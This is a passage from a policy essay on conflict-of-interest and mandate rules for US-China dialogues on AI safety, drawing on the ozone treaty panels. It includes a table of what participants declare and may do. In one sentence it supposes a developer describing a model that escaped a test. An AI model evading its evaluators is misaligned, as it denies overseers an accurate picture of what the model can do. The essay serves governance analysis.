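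Declarations take time and reduce participants' privacy. Almost every employee of a frontier developer would also have to declare a conflict, because so many own shares in their employer. If a conflict meant automatic exclusion, almost nobody who worked on the models could attend. The ozone panel's partial exclusions are more practical, but somebody has to decide when to apply them. In a small dialogue, that would probably be a convener who wants the company to come back.

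Each government could give its participants a written mandate stating which subjects they may discuss, whether they can carry messages and who they must report to. This would help a Chinese delegate judge whether an American executive was speaking for the White House. The mandate would not by itself replace an export licence.

A mandate would also make an unofficial dialogue more official, so a government could no longer disown an awkward idea as easily. Someone would also have to sign it, and Asia Society finds that no American agency is clearly responsible for model evaluation, release decisions or risk diplomacy with China, and that China has no evaluator of frontier risks with clear authority. A mandate from the wrong office could be worse than none if another agency later disowned it. For ordinary Track II talks, a short letter stating that the participants do *not* represent their government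 may be enough.

Company engineers could take part as technical experts without a say on policy. They would explain how a test works and what it misses, while other participants wrote any recommendations. Negotiators would still get most of the engineers' knowledge but would lose some good advice, because the person who best understands a test often has a sensible opinion on when to require it.

Technical advice is also hard to separate from policy. In the methyl bromide dispute, the technical question of whether growers had a workable alternative largely decided the policy. An engineer who says that a safety test would take six months is making a technical statement, but it may be enough to defeat the proposal. Conveners could ask for the evidence behind such an estimate and get a second estimate from a rival company or a government laboratory.

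Places in the talks for independent scientists and civil society groups would allow the scientists to challenge companies' claims and the groups to raise risks that neither companies nor governments want to discuss. Congress has already used mixed membership at home, in a national AI advisory committee. The commerce secretary appoints its members from industry, universities and civil society, according to Sandia National Laboratories.

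A larger group is slower, more expensive and more likely to leak. A seat also doesn't give a scientist access to unreleased models. Conveners would need to pay for travel and preparation, as UNEP does for some ozone experts, or the seats would go to organisations that can afford them. The seats should also go to people from both countries.

The ozone panel's code forbids members to represent outside interests before the panel. An AI dialogue could similarly forbid participants to discuss their own company's licences, contracts or investigations, with officials or with each other. The rule would take little effort to adopt, but participants could easily break it in informal conversation. It also wouldn't affect Nvidia's access to the president, because a company could still raise its licences outside the dialogue.

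The rule would have to let participants raise problems that affect everyone. For example, if export rules stop American engineers from describing a safety test to a Chinese developer on the Entity List, participants need to be able to say so. They could do that without mentioning which company wants to sell what.

An example of how the rules would work together is a hypothetical private meeting in Singapore about tests for dangerous AI abilities, which would end with a short list of recommendations.

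| Participant | What they declare | What they may do |
|---|---|---|
| Safety engineer at an American developer | Employer, shares and who paid for the trip | Discuss tests, but not write the recommendations |
| The same engineer, when the group turns to a model the company keeps secret | That they are withholding information | Leave until the topic changes |
| Professor with a grant from that developer | The grant | Take part, but step aside when the group rates that developer's test |
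| Former chip executive who still owns shares | The shares | Answer technical questions about chips, but not advise on export controls |
| Engineer at a Chinese developer | Employer, shares, any state post and who paid for the trip | The same as the American engineer |

The second row is the awkward one because the group would lose the engineer just when unpublished knowledge might matter most, and the departure would give the others reason to suspect that the company had something to hide. A convener could reduce the problem by telling participants the topics weeks ahead, so that companies could decide what to disclose before anyone travels.

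### Where the comparisons fail

The chemical treaty affected about 2,000 companies, so a trade association could collect their views and describe a common problem without identifying the plant that had it. But only a few companies train the most capable AI models. If one of three developers in the room describes a model that escaped a test, the others may quickly guess whose model it was, even if the speaker doesn't name the company.

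Balance is also difficult to achieve in a small group. The ozone committees have about 20 members each, so one can step aside and the rest will still have enough expertise. An AI dialogue might include only one person who has worked on the model under discussion. The best compromise is probably to let that person answer questions but not take part in decisions, though nobody else present may be able to check the answers.

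Chemical companies competed with one another, but the threat of intrusive inspections gave them a common interest. AI developers disagree about regulation and about China, so a single industry seat would in effect represent only the company that filled it. They can still share some safety work. Anthropic and the US nuclear security agency developed filters for dangerous nuclear questions, and Asia Society reports that other developers are receiving the method through the Frontier Model Forum. Sharing a filter is much easier than agreeing on a rule that would delay one company's next model but not another's.

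The ozone case suggests that companies are most helpful when a rule leaves them something to sell. American chemical firms had already stopped making chemical weapons, and the largest CFC producers had substitutes in development. A developer asked to share its testing methods is in a similar position, but one asked to stop training a larger model is closer to the methyl bromide producers. Conveners should probably expect company delegates to help less with limits on development than with tests, and bring more outside experts to the sessions on limits.

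The biggest difference is on the Chinese side. The ozone rules require members to take no instructions from any government, and a representative of a Chinese industry association has agreed to them. Nobody outside China can verify such a promise, which matters more when the subject is a technology that both countries' armed forces want. A Chinese developer that defied an official request could face far worse consequences than exclusion from a conference. American companies also face government pressure, but they can criticise the government in public and sue it, as Anthropic has done.

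Making independence a condition of attendance would therefore be unwise, because honest Chinese engineers might have to refuse to sign a declaration that less honest ones could sign anyway. A convener could instead ask everyone factual questions, such as who approved the trip, who will receive a report and whether the participant holds a state or party post. A Chinese engineer might not be free to answer all of them, but under the ozone panel's rule on withheld information could say so and stay out of the sessions where the answer matters.
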